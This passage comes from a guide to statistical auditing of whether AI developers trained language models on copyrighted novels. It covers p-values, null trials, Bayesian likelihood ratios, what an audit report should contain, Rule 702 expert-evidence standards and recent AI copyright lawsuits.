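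| Prior probability of use | After a flag with a ratio of 8 | Ratio of 73 | Ratio of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 42% | 80% |
| 5% | 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% | 99% | 99.8% |

The prior has to come from evidence outside the test, such as proof that the developer downloaded a pirate library containing the books. An auditor has no special authority on that question, so it's better to print a table like this one than to choose a prior for the court.

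### Extreme p-values

A t-test on a large archive can give a p-value of 10⁻³⁰. This p-value accounts only for sampling noise, and it assumes that the passages are independent and that nothing except training separates the two sets. When a p-value is that small, a failed assumption is a far more likely explanation than noise.

Suppose again that an editor's polish shifts an unused author's scores by 0.1 standard deviations. The typical p-value is 0.013 with 1,000 independent passages on each side, about 10⁻¹² with 10,000, and about 10⁻³⁰ with 26,000. The developer is innocent in all three cases, and the p-value falls only because there is more text. A larger shift needs much less text. The difference in date that Maini and colleagues found in WikiMIA would give a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰ with about 500 passages on each side.

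The possibility of a shift therefore sets a floor on the real error rate. If one unused corpus in 100 has comparison text this badly matched, an unused corpus produces such a p-value about once in 100 tests. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule then can't exceed 100, however small the p-value is, and a 5% prior probability that a corpus was used can't rise above 84%. The δ bound has the same floor, because δ doesn't shrink as the threshold falls.

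Null trials are the best evidence of how low a test's false positive rate is, and they can't support a figure near 10⁻³⁰. After 59 null trials without a false positive, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 5%. Even if the test has perfect power, the auditor can then defend a likelihood ratio of only 20, which raises a prior probability of 5% to about 51%. An auditor who gets a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ should report it as "below 0.001 if the assumptions hold" and give the limit from the null trials beside it.

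A permutation p-value also has a minimum. Niu and colleagues count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, just as the rank p-value counts the suspect itself, so with B random shuffles p can't be below 1/(B + 1). An auditor who leaves out the real labelling gets p = 0 whenever the real result beats every shuffle. This mistake is worst when many corpora are tested, because multiplying p by the number of tests leaves zero unchanged. If an association tests 500 unused corpora independently with 999 shuffles each, there is a 39% chance that at least one gets a p-value of zero and survives any correction. Rounding can cause the same problem, so an auditor whose software prints 0.00 should write "below 0.005".

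### What an audit report should contain

1. **The null hypothesis in words.** Zhang and colleagues point out that "the developer did not train on this text" is ambiguous, because it could include or exclude training sets that contain a near copy. They make it precise by imagining a developer who has collected the text and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. An auditor could write: "The developer trained the model without any of the 14 novels listed here, and without long extracts from them." The auditor should also state the hypothesis that the formula tests, which is narrower. A t-test can reject only the hypothesis that two averages are equal, and the energy test only the hypothesis that two distributions of scores are the same.

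2. **The origin of the known non-members.** For each comparison text, the auditor gives its source, its date, who supplied it and the evidence that the developer couldn't have had it. If that evidence is a training cutoff, the auditor also explains how anyone knows the cutoff.

3. **The unit of analysis.** "One author, 14 novels, 14,000 passages" tells the reader that the sample contains one author. "14,000 samples" hides this.

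4. **A plan fixed in advance.** It covers the model version, the scores, the aggregator, the treatment of outliers, the random splits, the rule for combining them, the threshold and the point at which testing stops. The auditor deposits it with a third party before the first query to the model. Niu and colleagues' guarantees also require the auditor to fix the full list of hypotheses in advance.

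5. **Everything the auditor tried.** This means every corpus, model and score, including pilot runs and abandoned analyses. If an author came forward because a chatbot seemed to know her plots, the auditor says so.

6. **Uncorrected and corrected p-values.** The auditor names the correction, the number of tests and the lowest p-value that the calibration set allows.

7. **Null trials.** The auditor reports the number of different unused corpora, how many the test flagged, the upper 95% limit, and whether the trials used the accused model or another one.

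8. **Power.** Readers need this to calculate the ratio in Bayes' rule and to interpret a negative result. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, measured an effect of training that the standard membership scores largely failed to recover. A large p-value may therefore mean only that the score is weak.

9. **Results with other comparison sets.** The auditor gives the p-value for every reasonable comparison set, and the size of the bias that would be enough to overturn the finding.

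10. **Materials for rerunning the test.** These are the code, the random seeds, the dates of the queries and the model's probability for every token. A company may withdraw or alter a commercial model, so the saved probabilities may be the only way to repeat the calculation.

### A poor finding and a sound one

Here is a poor version of an invented finding:

> Statistical analysis proves that the developer trained its model on Author A's novels. The chance that the developer is innocent is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

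A sound version might read:

> The auditor tested whether the developer trained Model M on any of Author A's 14 novels. A scored higher than all 499 comparison authors, whose books first appeared after the developer stopped collecting data. The p-value is 0.002, or 0.024 after correction for the 12 authors the auditor tested. At the same cut-off, the test flagged none of 120 further unused authors, so its false positive rate for such authors could be as high as 2.5%. On an open model with public training data, it flagged 18 of 60 authors whose novels were in that data. The comparison authors are all newer than A, and most are less well known. In a second comparison, with 60 better-known unused authors, two scored higher than A, and the uncorrected p-value was 0.049. Reviews and quotations of A's novels could explain part or all of the result. The result is some evidence that the developer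 trained on A's novels or close copies, but it does not show which novels the developer used or where it got them. The auditor deposited the plan before querying the model. The plan, the code, the scores and a list of every test are attached.

The sound version lets a reader calculate how likely the finding is to be true. The measured power is 30% and the highest plausible false positive rate is 2.5%, so the ratio of power to false positive rate is at least about 12 if power on Model M is similar. A ratio of 12 raises a prior of 5% to 39%, or a prior of 50% to 92%. The second comparison is the weakest point, because a correction for 12 tests would raise the p-value from 0.049 to 0.59. The developer's lawyers would find this anyway, so the auditor's credibility suffers less if the auditor reports it first.

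### Expert evidence in US courts

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether an expert may present such a finding in US federal court. The US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* gives the text in force since December 2023. The side that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data and comes from reliable methods, and that the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. "More likely than not" is the standard of proof for these requirements, not a threshold for the p-value, and the rule sets no maximum error rate.

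In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors for judges to consider. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), written by the reporter of the committee that drafted this latest amendment, quotes the committee's official note. Under the note, judges deciding whether to admit forensic testimony should obtain, where possible, an estimate of the "known or potential rate of error", based where appropriate on studies of how often the method gives accurate results.

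A set of null trials estimates the test's false positive rate, but a nominal threshold of 0.05 does not. No published study appears to have run null trials on authors' whole bodies of work, so an expert who testifies about such a body of work would probably have to supply them.

The note also tells forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty if their method is subjective. A t-test is a formula, but choosing the comparison text takes judgement. An expert who presents 10⁻³⁰ as the chance of error is claiming near certainty. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, says that under the amended rule judges should check that experts don't overstate their conclusions.

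Before the amendment, many courts left gaps in an expert's data for the jury to weigh. The new wording makes clear that the judge must first decide whether the data are sufficient. A developer can therefore ask the judge to exclude an audit because its comparison text is unsuitable, and the accuser then has to show that the text is good enough.

The committee also considered and rejected a separate rule for forensic experts. The draft rule would have required proof that a method is "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate for its intended use", based on studies conducted under conditions appropriate to that use. An auditor could still adopt this as a private standard. For a test that compares a novelist's drafts with her published books, null trials on random halves of the Pile wouldn't meet that standard.

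A claimant in a civil case must also persuade the court that the copying itself is more likely than not. If that standard is taken literally, a prior of 5% requires a ratio above 19, and the novelist's p-value of 0.013 supports 12 at most. A prior of 20% requires a ratio above 4. Courts don't usually calculate this way, but the example shows how much the claim depends on the rest of the evidence, which determines the prior.

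### What AI copyright cases have relied on

No US court appears to have ruled on whether dataset inference is admissible. In the cases so far, judges have mostly considered documents, employees' statements and the contents of known datasets.

A group of authors is suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. Judge Charles Breyer first dismissed their claim about a family of models called DBRX, but said they could refile it if discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, produced supporting facts. It did, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2026) let the new claim proceed. The new allegations drew partly on statements by Databricks employees, which the public version of the order largely redacts.

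Databricks objected that the authors alleged copying only during the development of DBRX, not in its final training dataset. Breyer replied that the allegations tied the copying to DBRX, and that evidence at a later stage would determine how close the connection was. This dispute matters to an auditor because even a perfect test of the finished model could miss books that a developer copied during development and then left out of the final training data.

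Nvidia also failed to have a similar case dismissed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026), the court found it plausible that Nvidia had trained a model on a dataset that included the authors' books. In Strike 3's lawsuit against Meta, the film company's exhibits concern downloads. At a hearing described in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seems Leery of Meta’s Bid to Toss Porn Copyright Suit* (2026), the judge said that the pattern could "arguably go beyond mere coincidence". Her remark is an informal version of rejecting a null hypothesis, though she didn't rule that day and nobody had tested a model.

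Experts have begun to face challenges over a related question, whether a model has memorised a work. Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the defendants in the Databricks case asked the judge to exclude a witness who, they said, had prompted ChatGPT and repeated its answers. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that in August authors in a California case argued that an expert who used a language model for testing easily passed a low bar for admissibility. Whatever the judges decide, an auditor who uses a language model to write paraphrases or judge similarity should expect the same challenge and measure how often that model is wrong.

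Zhang and colleagues note that plaintiffs usually offer verbatim extraction as evidence instead of membership scores. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) explains that courts can infer copying from reproduced or very similar output combined with evidence that the developer had access to the work. It lists membership inference as one possible source of evidence of access.

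Training records answer the question more directly, since an expert who can search the training data for sentences from a novel doesn't need a null distribution. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* concludes that transparent records of where data came from are the most reliable basis for such claims, with statistics as a supplement. Records would also help where a developer has disguised its training text by rewriting it while keeping its meaning. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) considers this case and finds membership inference of limited use as evidence in such disputes.

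Training records are hard to get. Morgante (2025), in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma for Copyright Holders*, asks how owners can prove use while developers keep the datasets secret. Even in the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup complained that the company had "refused to come clean" about which pirated works it used in training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*. The settlement avoided this problem by listing the works that Anthropic had downloaded. Omissions from such a list also matter, because owners of unlisted works get no payment but can still sue, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026).

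*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* proposes that courts shift the burden of proof to developers or draw an adverse inference (assume that withheld evidence would have hurt the side withholding it). This seems reasonable when a developer has good records and won't show them. But a small developer with poor records could lose a case because of a false positive, so a court would need more than one weak p-value before shifting the burden.

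A modest p-value may be more useful earlier in a case, because a complaint needs only enough facts to make the claim plausible and doesn't have to meet Rule 702, which applies to testimony. A carefully reported test could help an author reach discovery, where the records can confirm or correct its result.

### Objections from the developer

The developer will probably challenge the comparison text first. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* warns that differences between domains can be mistaken for evidence of training, and that in most of the settings it tested, the error rate at any useful threshold is too high to justify accusing someone over an individual document. The auditor can respond with null trials on similar corpora, a second comparison set and a run on an older model. None of these checks rules out the effect of fame unless some of the unused books were equally well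 known.

A developer may instead admit that the model learned the text but say that it did so from another source. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, and Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could learn to do this from a Wikipedia page. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues more broadly that standard audits confuse training on an exact record with exposure to similar content. The auditor's best answer is to claim less, for example that the model was trained on "these novels or close copies". The objection then helps the developer little if the close copy is a pirated scan of the same novel, but it succeeds if the model was trained only on reviews and quotations.

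A plan deposited in advance, a complete list of tests and a corrected p-value are enough to answer the accusation that the auditor kept testing until something turned up. This is the easiest accusation to answer, but only if the auditor prepared for it, because the auditor can't create a dated plan afterwards.

Developers can also argue that a test with a good record on Pythia may fail on a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues make this point about evaluations on open models in general. For false positives, testers can respond by running the null trials on the commercial model itself, which requires only text that the developer can't have used. Power is harder to measure there because it requires text that the developer is known to have used. Public text that the developer admits using can serve, but power measured on Wikipedia is a poor guide to power on a novel.

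An auditor should concede Zhang and colleagues' most basic objection, that the false positive rate over retrainings is unknown, and state that the reported rate is calculated over unused corpora. If the developer denies having the books, it can let a neutral expert search the training data under a confidentiality order. A match would show that the data contained the text. A search that finds no match would clear the developer only if the records are complete and the expert has looked for reformatted copies.
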